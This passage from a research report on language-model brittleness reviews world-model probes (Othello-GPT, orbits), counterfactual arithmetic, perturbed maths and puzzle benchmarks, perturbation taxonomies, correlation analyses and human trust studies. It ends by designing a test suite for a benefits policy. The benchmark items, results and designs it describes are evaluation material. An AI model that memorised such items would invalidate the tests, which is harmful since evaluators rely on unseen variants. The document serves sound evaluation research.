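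The failure of the specially trained transformer may depend on how the researchers encoded coordinates. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. The model had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions a model can't calculate distances or forces.

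Liu and colleagues gave the model ordinary numbers instead of bins, added noise to the positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited how many past positions it could use. The model fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it had a long history, but developed internal representations of Newtonian forces when it had only the last few positions.

This is good evidence that transformers can learn such a law. But the last change gives the model a strong hint, because in Newton's physics a planet's next position depends only on its present state, not its earlier path. Liu and colleagues also used simpler orbits, with one planet and a fixed sun. Their result is more useful for explaining the original failure than for predicting what a large general-purpose model will learn.

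### Models that track an Othello board

The best evidence that sequence models can learn a world model comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over their opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learns to predict legal moves from lists of previous moves, without being given the board.

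Researchers trained probes to read from the model's internal activity whether each square on the Othello board was empty, black or white. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes were wrong about 26.2% of squares in an untrained network and 1.7% in the trained one. The error rate for the untrained network shows how well a probe can do without anything the model has learned.

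Those probes were small neural networks, which might have reconstructed part of the board themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that a much simpler probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, was enough. It was right about 75% of the time when classifying squares as black, white or empty, but 99.6% of the time when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent, or empty. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so it stores the board from the point of view of whoever moves next.

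A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal values directly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which they made an empty square register as occupied by the current player. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves.

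Vafa and colleagues used their automaton metrics to test two Othello models from the 2022 study, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. The results largely reconcile the Othello evidence with the taxi study.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid games with a 10% chance of a detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Computer-generated | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

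Both models had done similarly well on legal next moves and on probes. But strong players make only some of the legal moves, and taxi drivers take only some of the possible routes, so training data from either covers fewer of the possible situations. In both cases, the model with more varied training data handled detours far better.

Even a good internal board may not help with every new task. In the study of orbits, Vafa and colleagues also ran the inductive bias probe on Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and retrained models on 100 examples. The retrained models often made different predictions for different histories that led to the same board. They also tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal next moves. The models seem to have mostly learned the parts of the board they needed to predict moves.

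Arbitrary labels are a harsh test, because no natural feature of the board predicts them. The earlier training clearly helped on more natural questions. A transformer that had learned Othello moves identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The evidence is therefore weaker than the study's summary suggests, at least for Othello.

A single model can also learn several sets of rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on mixtures of Othello variants, and probes could still recover the board state for each variant. The models' predictions were only about 0.5% worse than those of models trained on one game. But all the variants were in the training data, so the study doesn't test how a model handles a new rule.

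### Arithmetic in base 9

With general language models, researchers usually can't list every state of the world or control the training data, but they can change a rule and see whether the model follows it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) did this with two-digit addition. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, and the correct answer is 63. A model that answers 62 has added in base 10.

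The researchers chose bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while 9 and 11 are rare, although adding in base 9 is hardly more difficult than in base 8. If a model does much worse in base 9, this is probably because it has seen fewer examples. The researchers also checked whether the models understood the notation by asking which number comes next. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20. A model that answers this correctly but still adds in base 10 understands the rule but doesn't apply it.

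The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 on 11 tasks with altered rules, including addition. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the models had some abstract ability but often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer well. Those models are now more than three years old, and the method remains more useful than the results, particularly the check that separates understanding a rule from using it.

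### Mathematics problems with a small decisive change

Later studies changed one condition in a familiar problem. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and wrote two variants of each, both with a new answer and wording close to the original. The original method solves the simple variant but not the hard one.

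| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The small drops on simple variants are consistent with the mild effect of changing the numbers in GSM-Symbolic. Huang and colleagues deliberately made the hard variants more difficult than the original problems, so even a capable student would do worse on them, and the larger drops there don't directly measure brittleness.

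In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a fixed order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but now the second presenter has to be in the middle. This is true in a third of the cases where they sit together, so the answer is 1/36.

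Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in half of its 20 attempts. In 30% of its mistakes, it reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors on hard variants and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods. If o1-mini's errors in that sample are typical, memorised methods made it fail about 8% of the hard variants, which is about half the size of its accuracy drop. The sample is so small that the true share could easily be half as large or one and a half times as large. Showing models the original problem with its solution sometimes led to worse answers, because they copied a method that no longer applied.

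### Classic puzzles with a twist

Other tests avoid the problem of added difficulty by making the changed question no harder than the original. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with RoR-Bench, a set of Chinese puzzles at roughly primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. They meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the variant, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

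Yan and colleagues tested models on 158 pairs of written problems. They then repeated the test with an instruction that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow its literal meaning, to check whether models were treating the change as a typo.

| Model | Original | Variant | Variant with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
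| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3% | 13.2% | 13.5% |

The models that reasoned at length did better on the originals but hardly better on the variants. Some of the drop comes from the test's design. The researchers picked originals that leading models could already solve, which makes a drop more likely. Also, 32 of the written variants have no solution, and a model trained on problems that always have one may be less likely to answer that there is none. But even if every model had failed all 32, that would explain only about 20 points of the average 52-point drop.

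The instruction helped some models more than others. It closed about a fifth of o1's gap, but the average drop across all models shrank only from 52 to 47 points. It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and models often became too strict about wording, for example refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating the standard solution or a justification that no longer fitted. People's better results suggest that the alterations were clear enough to notice. The researchers also reworded any puzzle for which a model found an unintended but valid answer. Prompting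 for more structured thinking improved the results but didn't close the gap.

The commercial models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates may not apply to current models. On Choi and Kwon's commonsense questions, the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept an outdated answer only about a tenth of the time, far below the failure rates on RoR-Bench. The comparison is only partial, because Choi and Kwon's updates stated the change openly, whereas RoR-Bench hides it in a single phrase of a familiar puzzle.

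### Learning an unfamiliar environment

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, places a model in small interactive environments without explaining the rules, so the model has to work them out by acting and watching what happens. According to the foundation, the best score under comparable conditions rose from 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

That is strong evidence against any general claim that language models can't learn how an unfamiliar world works, because a system can't rely on the standard solution to a puzzle it has never seen.

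The benchmark doesn't directly measure brittleness, because it doesn't pair a familiar environment with a slightly changed one. A model may score low because it explores or plans poorly, and a high score doesn't show that it would notice if a rule changed after it had learned the environment. A model could also do well in new environments and still make the errors in RoR-Bench, since those errors depend on familiarity. A direct test would let the model master an environment, change one rule without announcing it, and count how many moves the model makes before it adapts. Testing the model in an unchanged copy of the environment would show how often it makes similar mistakes anyway.

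### Why a model keeps the old answer

Suppose a model still answers yes after the roadworks are added. There are at least three possible explanations. It may lack a coherent world model, so that it can't work out how a delay affects the arrival time. It may have a sound model but fail to apply it, perhaps because it settles on an answer before doing the calculation. Or it may habitually read an altered question as the familiar one, and so ignore the roadworks.

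A tester can begin to separate these explanations with two further requests, each in a new conversation that contains the altered question:

| Explanation | "Restate the question in your own words" | "When does the bus arrive today?" |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent world model | Includes the roadworks | A wrong time, or different times for different wordings |
| Sound model, not applied | Includes the roadworks | 8:55 |
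| Habit of reading the familiar question | Leaves out the roadworks | 8:35 |

The method isn't conclusive, because asking for a restatement may draw the model's attention to a detail it would otherwise have missed. The tester should also look for the same signs in the reasoning the model writes when it answers normally, although that reasoning may not show everything that led to the answer.

The failures in these studies seem to have different causes. The taxi models trained on shortest routes come closest to having no coherent world model, since their routes implied an impossible map and they failed after a single detour. A system that passes the check on base 9 notation but adds in base 10 more likely has a world model that it fails to apply. This explanation also fits most of the failures in Choi and Kwon's safety dilemmas, where nearly all the written explanations reflected the update.

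The failures on the question about cars that never meet look more like a tendency to read the question as its familiar version. The gains from Yan's instruction suggest that some models detected the changed phrase and corrected it as a typo, which is often the right way to handle a real user's message. But the instruction can't help a model that doesn't detect the change, so its modest effect doesn't rule out this tendency as the main cause.

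## Whether the five kinds fail separately

The five kinds of brittleness involve different changes to a question, but they may reflect the same weakness in a model. If a model has low confidence in its answer about whether Anna will be on time, a typo, a reversed list of options or a sentence about soup could each make it answer wrongly. A tester would then record three kinds of brittleness, although all three errors came from the model's low confidence on that question.

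Two kinds of brittleness are separate if a model's results on one don't predict its results on the other. They have separate causes if fixing one doesn't fix the other. The evidence suggests that models have more than one kind of brittleness, but not that there are exactly five or that Nguyen's list divides them correctly. No study found for this report measures all five kinds on the same models, so the evidence comes from studies that divide brittleness in other ways.

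### Other ways to divide brittleness

Ribeiro and colleagues organize CheckList as a grid of language abilities and types of test. The abilities include vocabulary, negation, logic, and robustness to typos and irrelevant changes. The types are invariance tests, directional expectation tests and minimum functionality tests. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple questions that checks one ability without comparing an original with a variant.

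*PromptRobust* (2023) divides its attacks into four levels. Character-level attacks add typos, word-level attacks substitute synonyms or similar words, and sentence-level attacks add irrelevant sentences. For semantic-level attacks, the researchers had GPT-4 write prompts in six other languages, then machine-translated them into English. *PromptBench* (2023), a software library for testing models, uses the same levels and describes the semantic one as simulating the language styles of different regions. This level is much narrower than semantic brittleness, which also covers negation and converse relations.

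*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the edits that AI agents may face into 12 families, one for each combination of four targets and three types. An edit can target the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of a software tool. The three types are missing, redundant and incorrect information.

The table shows where the five variants of the bus question would probably go in each scheme, including Brittlebench's four groups.

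| Variant | CheckList | PromptRobust | Brittlebench | AgentPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hosptial" (lexical) | Robustness, invariance test | Character level | Word-level change | Request, incorrect |
| Options reversed (structural) | Logic, invariance test | No place | No place | No place |
| "will she avoid being late?" (semantic) | Negation or antonyms, invariance test | Semantic level | Paraphrase | No place |
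| Soup at the café (contextual) | Robustness, invariance test | Sentence level | Added material | Request, redundant |
| Roadworks (world-model) | An ability the tester adds, directional expectation test | No place | No place | No place |
| **Kinds left out** | None | Structural, world-model | Structural, world-model | Structural, semantic, world-model |

CheckList can cover all five kinds because it separates the type of test from the ability being tested. But it groups lexical and contextual brittleness together by putting typos and irrelevant additions under the same ability. Results can also vary widely within a single ability. In the tests of time, for example, RoBERTa failed 96.8% of those that distinguish "is" from "used to be" but none of those that distinguish "before becoming" from "after becoming".

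Nguyen's list has its own gap, which AgentPerturb exposes. If someone deletes the arrival time from the bus question, the right answer becomes "impossible to tell". The bus still runs as before, so the situation hasn't changed, and none of the five kinds clearly covers the deletion.

Romanou and colleagues compared 11 earlier studies and tools across five areas, such as word-level changes and paraphrases, and found that none covered more than three. Brittlebench covers all five, but they aren't the same as Nguyen's kinds. It also never reorders the options or changes the right answer.

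### Drops by group in Brittlebench

The table shows the average accuracy drop on the six multiple-choice benchmarks under the most damaging change in each group. Figures in brackets are mean drops over all changes in the group, calculated from Brittlebench's detailed results. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 (3.2) | 1.87 (−0.2) | 1.56 (1.0) | 0.38 (0.1) |
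| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 (5.5) | 0.77 (0.0) | 4.75 (4.3) | 5.66 (5.0) |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 (2.7) | 16.47 (6.0) | 0.95 (0.3) | 0.60 (0.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 (5.8) | 21.61 (9.5) | 14.78 (5.2) | 0.00 (−2.6) |

If models differed only in the degree of one general weakness, two models with similar drops in one group should have similar drops in the others. Claude and Qwen3 8B lose similar amounts to word-level noise, but Qwen loses almost nine times as much to padding. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty, and their 95% interval for the padding drop is 0.15 to 4.77 points for Claude and 10.42 to 24.38 for Qwen. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of benchmarks, and Qwen must have some weakness to padding besides its trouble with noisy words.

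The other contrasts in the table are less informative. GPT-5 lost almost as much on average from paraphrases (5.0 points) as from word-level noise (5.5). The gap looks much larger in the table because the table shows only the worst result for each, out of three paraphrase changes and six noise changes. Leaving padding aside, GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under 10 of the 12 changes, which looks more like a general sensitivity to edits than like several separate weaknesses. A lucky score on the original questions could produce the same pattern, but this seems less likely because GPT-5 scored within a point of the original on all three padded versions.

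All three kinds of paraphrase raised Llama's accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, so its 0.00 for paraphrases doesn't mean that they had no effect. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. The low figures in that column may therefore reflect GPT-4o's writing as much as the models' robustness.

Llama's padding figure comes almost entirely from quotation marks, which lowered its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, about the level of guessing. Spaces and line breaks each lowered it by less than 4 points. Among the additions, a persona lowered accuracy by 14.8 points and an emotional phrase by 2.5. The large drops therefore come from particular edits and don't show a weakness to padding or added material in general.

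Even cleanly measured drops in accuracy couldn't settle whether two kinds of brittleness are separate. Suppose typos make a model fail items 1 to 10 of a test and soup sentences make it fail items 11 to 20. Accuracy drops equally in both cases, but the two changes affect different items. Conversely, a few typos and many typos lower accuracy by different amounts through the same weakness.

Types of perturbation that are equally difficult can still break different items, so equal difficulty doesn't show that they share a cause. This limits the evidence for the view that the types are all alike. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) suggests that they are "largely equivalent" and may just be different ways of adding noise. It cites ToRR, another robustness benchmark, where no type was consistently harder than the others. That result fits GPT-5's profile better than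 Qwen's.

Combining perturbations may not show whether the kinds fail separately. If two changes break the same items, the second should add little harm. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions for Qwen3 8B, and some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45 points, far more than any single change. But they found in other experiments that more typos in a prompt also did more harm, so a second change may worsen the same weakness rather than expose a different one.

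### Whether the same tasks fail

Xu and colleagues come closer to the right comparison because they look at individual tasks. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon has tasks that require several software tools. Each model attempted every task once in its original form and once with an edit from each of the 12 families.

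On average, edits reduced the APEX-Agents score from 70.3 to 55.0, a relative loss of 21.8%, and the Toolathlon score from 25.0 to 18.4, a loss of 26.4%. More capable models tended to lose less, but the association was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash were one point apart on a general capability index, yet Pro lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and Flash lost 46.6%.

A model's robustness on one benchmark also didn't predict its robustness on the other well. In the five models with full results, changes to procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while changes to the user's request did the most on Toolathlon. These results don't fit well with a single trait of general robustness, although chance could explain much of the pattern, since there were only 25 tasks and one attempt at each version.

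The researchers then tested whether tasks whose scores fall under one family of edits also have lower scores under the others. For 75 combinations of model and task, they calculated the change in score under each family, ranked the changes, and adjusted for the model and its score on the original task. They then calculated a correlation for each of the 66 pairs of the 12 families, which would be 1 if the changes under both families ranked in exactly the same order and about 0 if they were unrelated.

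| What the two families share | Pairs | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same target | 12 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Same type | 18 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.49 |
| Neither | 36 | 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.51 |

The intervals for 58 of the 66 pairs exclude zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends more on where an edit occurs than on what it does to the information. The evidence for this is slight, because the advantage of sharing a target is only 0.06 to 0.08 and both intervals for it start at 0.00. Families with nothing in common still correlate at 0.39, which is more striking.

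That could mean that one weakness lies behind most of the failures. But a correlation of this size can also arise when the edits do nothing at all. Suppose a model passes half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and no edit makes any difference. One attempt at each original task doesn't perfectly separate the easy tasks from the hard ones. A tenth of the tasks that the model passes are hard ones it passed by luck, and it will probably fail most of their edited versions. After adjusting for the first attempt, the results of any two later attempts have a correlation of

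$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.8^2}{0.82 \times 0.18} \approx 0.39.$$

The numerator is the variance in the true pass rate among tasks with the same first result, and the denominator is the total variance in their later results. Scores fell in the real study, so the edits clearly did some harm. But without reruns of the original tasks, we can't tell how much of the 0.39 is shared brittleness and how much is ordinary unreliability. Unreliability would raise all 66 correlations alike, so it wouldn't explain why the correlations are slightly higher between edits that share a target.

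One model's reasoning gives some support to a shared cause. Xu and colleagues read the reasoning in 30 cases where DeepSeek V4 Flash completed the original task but failed the edited one. In 27 of them, the model never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion, and in 13 its first error was to accept a corrupted value and continue with it. A habit of not checking inputs could lead to failures under many kinds of edit. The researchers didn't examine edited tasks that the model completed, though, so we don't know whether it checked its inputs more carefully there.

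These findings apply to the five kinds only by analogy. The incorrect type mixes typos with wrong names for tools, no family consists of reordering or faithful paraphrase, and the researchers rejected any edit that made a different answer correct. The study does suggest that the location of an edit matters, which Nguyen's list does not account for. A typo in a user's question and a typo in a tool's description are both lexical, but an agent may handle them quite differently.

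### Rankings that depend on the measure

The apparent differences between kinds also depend on what the researcher measures. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied six changes to passages from Wikipedia and gave them to small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. One measure was output divergence, the share of the model's continuation that differs from its continuation of the clean text. The other was negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. For the smallest GPT-2, the results at a 30% rate of change were:

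| Change | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood (3.92 for clean text) |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters did the most damage by the first measure and random tokens by the second. The two least damaging changes, synonyms and shuffling, also switched order between the measures. At a 5% rate, random characters did the most damage on both measures, so the ranking depends on the rate as well as the measure.

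The amounts of damage aren't really equal, either. A 30% chance of replacing each character alters about 83% of five-letter words, whereas replacing 30% of words leaves the other 70% intact. Matching the number of damaged words might well change the ranking. Claims that models are weaker against one kind than another therefore need to state both the measure used and the amount of damage.

Chan and colleagues also looked for shared causes inside GPT-2. One at a time, they restored the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, to their state on the clean passage. Heads with a stronger tendency to copy tokens generally repaired the model's predictions more, both after random token replacement (correlation 0.74) and after shuffling (0.60). Lexical and structural changes may therefore harm the same components. But the researchers caution that these heads may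 have more influence on everything the model does. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and the experiment didn't involve questions with right and wrong answers.

### Where causes differ

Repairs are better evidence of separate causes than profiles are, and the evidence is clearest for structural brittleness. Song and colleagues trace biases in models to human errors in the training text, the architecture of the network, and later training on people's ratings. They cite research finding that causal masking, which limits a model to the text before each point, produces order effects whatever the training data. Tree attention removes the effect of option order, which fits this explanation, and there is no obvious reason why it would help a model read a misspelt word.

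World-model brittleness is probably also separate, because it can get worse as the other kinds lessen. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the classifiers they studied.

The distinction between lexical and semantic brittleness looks weaker. Nguyen's lexical kind includes both typos and synonyms, but in Brittlebench the effect of synonyms is closer to that of paraphrases. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B each lost more than 4 points to typos, but less than half a point to a paraphrase, whether it changed the vocabulary or the grammar. Kostić and colleagues also found a small gap between the effects of synonyms and grammatical changes on SQuAD.

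Separating corrupted text from clean rewording might therefore predict failures better than the current division between lexical and semantic changes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Brittlebench's typos are so dense and a fluent paraphrase contains no errors. The gap might be much smaller with one typo per question.

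## Why and how to test all five

The case for testing all five kinds of brittleness has three premises:

1. A model can pass one kind of test and fail another.
2. Ordinary use exposes models to all five kinds of change.
3. People who have seen a model succeed tend to trust it on questions it can't answer.

If these claims are true and a model has passed only one kind of test, people will rely on it in situations where it fails, and the failures will surprise them.

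There is good evidence that results on one kind of brittleness don't carry over to another. Romanou and colleagues, for example, found that noisy words hurt Claude Opus 4.5 far more than paraphrases did. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reliably predict brittleness either. Xu and colleagues tested two agents, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max, that both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks. On the edited tasks, Hunyuan lost 15.5% of its score and Qwen lost 43.1%.

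All five changes can also arise in practice. Someone who asks a council about a benefit may misspell words on a phone. The council's website and its app may list the same options in different orders. One person asks "Do I qualify?" and another asks "Will they turn me down?" Many people add irrelevant family details, and the rules themselves change. Xu and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that relies on an outdated policy document and approves a refund that the current rules prohibit. The frequency of each change varies by service.

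### What people expect from a model

The evidence on trust comes mainly from Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

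For most random pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change people's estimate for the second, so the researchers had to search for pairs where it did. But the changes were partly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, a small language model correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time.

Some of the misleading pairs look just like brittleness. In one, Llama 2 70B worked out which position a football player held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

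Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well people's expectations matched the abilities of eight models. When a wrong answer counted the same as a right one, GPT-4 had the best match, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, it had the worst, with 0.379. The researchers conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious, because people become overconfident in them. The evidence that GPT-4 ranks last is weak, because the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392, and each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and uses a model's estimates in place of people's actual beliefs.

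The scores themselves are more informative than the ranking. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, a score is roughly 1 minus people's average confidence on the questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.38 means people were, on average, about 62% confident in wrong answers. The figure was about the same for all eight models.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. If people recognise the first model's limits, they give it only arithmetic and it gets everything right. When they see the second model do multivariable calculus, they assume it can do the simpler kind too. They give it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, and it gets a third of them wrong.

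Applying this to brittleness is an extrapolation, because the study didn't ask whether people who see a model cope with typos expect it to cope with a new rule. Its participants also saw only one answer at a time, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, other research is consistent with the extrapolation. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty, so a success on a task that people find hard strongly raises their opinion of it. A model that solves competition mathematics will probably seem able to handle a changed bus timetable. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes a tendency to decide that a model either can or can't do something, a view that doesn't fit a model that can do it only with some wordings.

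The same habit can make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that a model can fail an easy task and still perform well overall, so a single mistake caused by a typo may put people off a useful model.

### A program that always answers yes

A program that answers yes to everything gets the bus question right, both in its original form and after the typo, the reordered options, the restatement and the sentence about soup. If the correct answer is yes for 60 of 100 items, the program scores 60% on the originals and 60% after any change that doesn't alter the correct answers. Its accuracy drop and flip rate are both zero, which makes it more robust than Claude Opus 4.5 by those measures.

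A test in which the right answer changes exposes the program immediately. But change tests alone would reward the opposite fault, as these three programs show:

| Program | Original (yes) | Soup sentence (yes) | Roadworks (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Answers no whenever there is an extra sentence | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Works out when the bus arrives | Right | Right | Right |

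The safest design tests each item with an irrelevant addition in one version and a relevant addition, in similar wording, in another. The model passes only if it answers all the versions correctly. Negated questions such as "Will she be late?" also catch the first program.

### Objections

Failures of different kinds tend to occur on the same items, but not consistently enough for a tester to run one kind of test and infer the rest. The effects of the edits that Xu and colleagues made correlate at about 0.39, even between types of edit that have nothing in common. At that correlation, the results for one type account for only about 15% of the variation in another, though some of the remaining variation is probably noise. A pilot with a few hundred items can show whether two kinds of change break the same items for a particular model. If they do, the tester can use fewer items for one of them.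 Invariance tests can never replace change tests, though, because a program that always answers yes passes every invariance test.

A model may also work in a setting where some changes to the input never happen. If a web form builds every question from drop-down menus, nobody can make a typo, and testing for typos wastes money. This is a good reason to leave a kind of brittleness out of the tests, as long as someone has checked how people use the service.

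A model that is robust in one setting may be brittle in another, so results from a different setting are not a good reason to skip a test. Kimi K3 lost 2.5% of its score on APEX-Agents but 28.1% on Toolathlon. GLM-5.2 was more robust than GLM-5.1 on APEX-Agents but much less robust on Toolathlon, where it lost 55.6% and GLM-5.1 lost 22.1%. With 25 tasks per benchmark, chance may explain part of these differences. Services also change, and a form that has only menus today may have a text box next year.

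Another objection is that perfect consistency is too much to ask, since people don't achieve it either. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites an American poll from December 2008 in which 78% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 88% of those who had just answered a question about President Bush's performance. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* describes a survey by Moore of about 1,000 people, half of whom answered each pair of questions in the opposite order. In all four pairs, the order affected the answers by more than chance could explain. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* reports a survey experiment in which wording also affected the answers.

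These effects do not always appear. Pew Research Center (2019) looked at the order of answer options in 21 of its surveys. The average effect was 3 percentage points when people ticked all the options that applied and zero when they had to answer each one separately. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no effect of question order among 874 people in a German online panel. Pew Research Center still advises keeping a question's wording the same and its place in the questionnaire similar when measuring change over time.

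Most of this evidence is about opinions, where no answer is correct and an earlier question may bring something relevant to mind. Whether someone qualifies for a benefit under a written rule does have a correct answer, so a fairer comparison would be with trained benefits advisers who answer the same variants. If the advisers get 1% of reworded cases wrong and the model gets 5% wrong, the model is brittle. If both get 5% wrong, the wording of the questions may be the problem.

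Finally, developers may train their models on published perturbations. Brittlebench's code is public, so anyone can generate its 15 changes. This training is useful if it makes a model better at reading misspellings in general, but the model may only learn to handle those particular edits, and then a good score no longer predicts how it will handle others. To check, a tester can keep some changes of each kind private, such as spelling mistakes from real messages, and compare the model's results on the private and published changes. The tester should also repeat the change tests after any such training, since Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against meaningless changes can make a classifier miss meaningful ones.

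### A suite for a benefits policy

Here is an item from a test of a model that answers questions about a benefit, with a made-up policy:

> A household qualifies for the winter heating grant if its income is below £1,800 a month and at least one member is 66 or over. Maria is 70 and lives alone on £1,650 a month. She applies on 12 January. Does she qualify? (A) Yes (B) No (C) Impossible to tell

The right answer is yes. The prompt includes the policy because the answer must not depend on what the model learned about real benefits in training. These are variants for the five kinds:

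| Kind | Change | Right answer | Validity check | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "houshold", "qualifes" | Yes | A program confirms that no number, date or "not" has changed | Accuracy drop |
| Structural | The options rotate | Yes, under a new letter | No option refers to another | Flip rate between pairs of orders |
| Semantic | "Is she ineligible?" | No | Two people answer it without seeing the original | Share of items right in both versions |
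| Contextual | "Her sister in Leeds has £2,100 a month." | Yes | A benefits specialist confirms that no value of the sister's income would matter | Accuracy drop |
| World-model | "For applications from 1 January, the income limit is £1,600." | No | Two people work out the new answer separately | Share of items right in both versions |

The world-model test also needs a version in which the new limit is £1,700. Maria still qualifies under that limit, so a model can't score well just by answering "no" whenever a limit changes. For the same reason, the correct answer to some of the original items should be "no" or "impossible to tell", and some rule changes should turn a "no" into a "yes".

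The tester should also delete Maria's income, a test that the five kinds don't cover. The right answer then becomes "impossible to tell". On Toolathlon, deleting information from the user's request did far more harm than any other type of edit.

Subtle changes to a rule may be harder to handle than dramatic ones. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High failed more often when a software tool's description was false than when a tool was missing. They suggest that an agent is more likely to notice a missing tool, whereas a false description produces no error message. The evidence is slight, as the net loss was about four tasks out of 19 with the false description and one with the missing tool. But it is a reason to test small changes to the income limit as well as announcements that the grant has ended.

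### How many items

The number of test items needed depends on how small a drop the tester wants to detect. Suppose a change turns 4% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a net drop of 2 points. These rates are realistic. When Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 83,870 questions with and without chain of thought, it answered 4.1% correctly only with chain of thought and 1.7% only without it.

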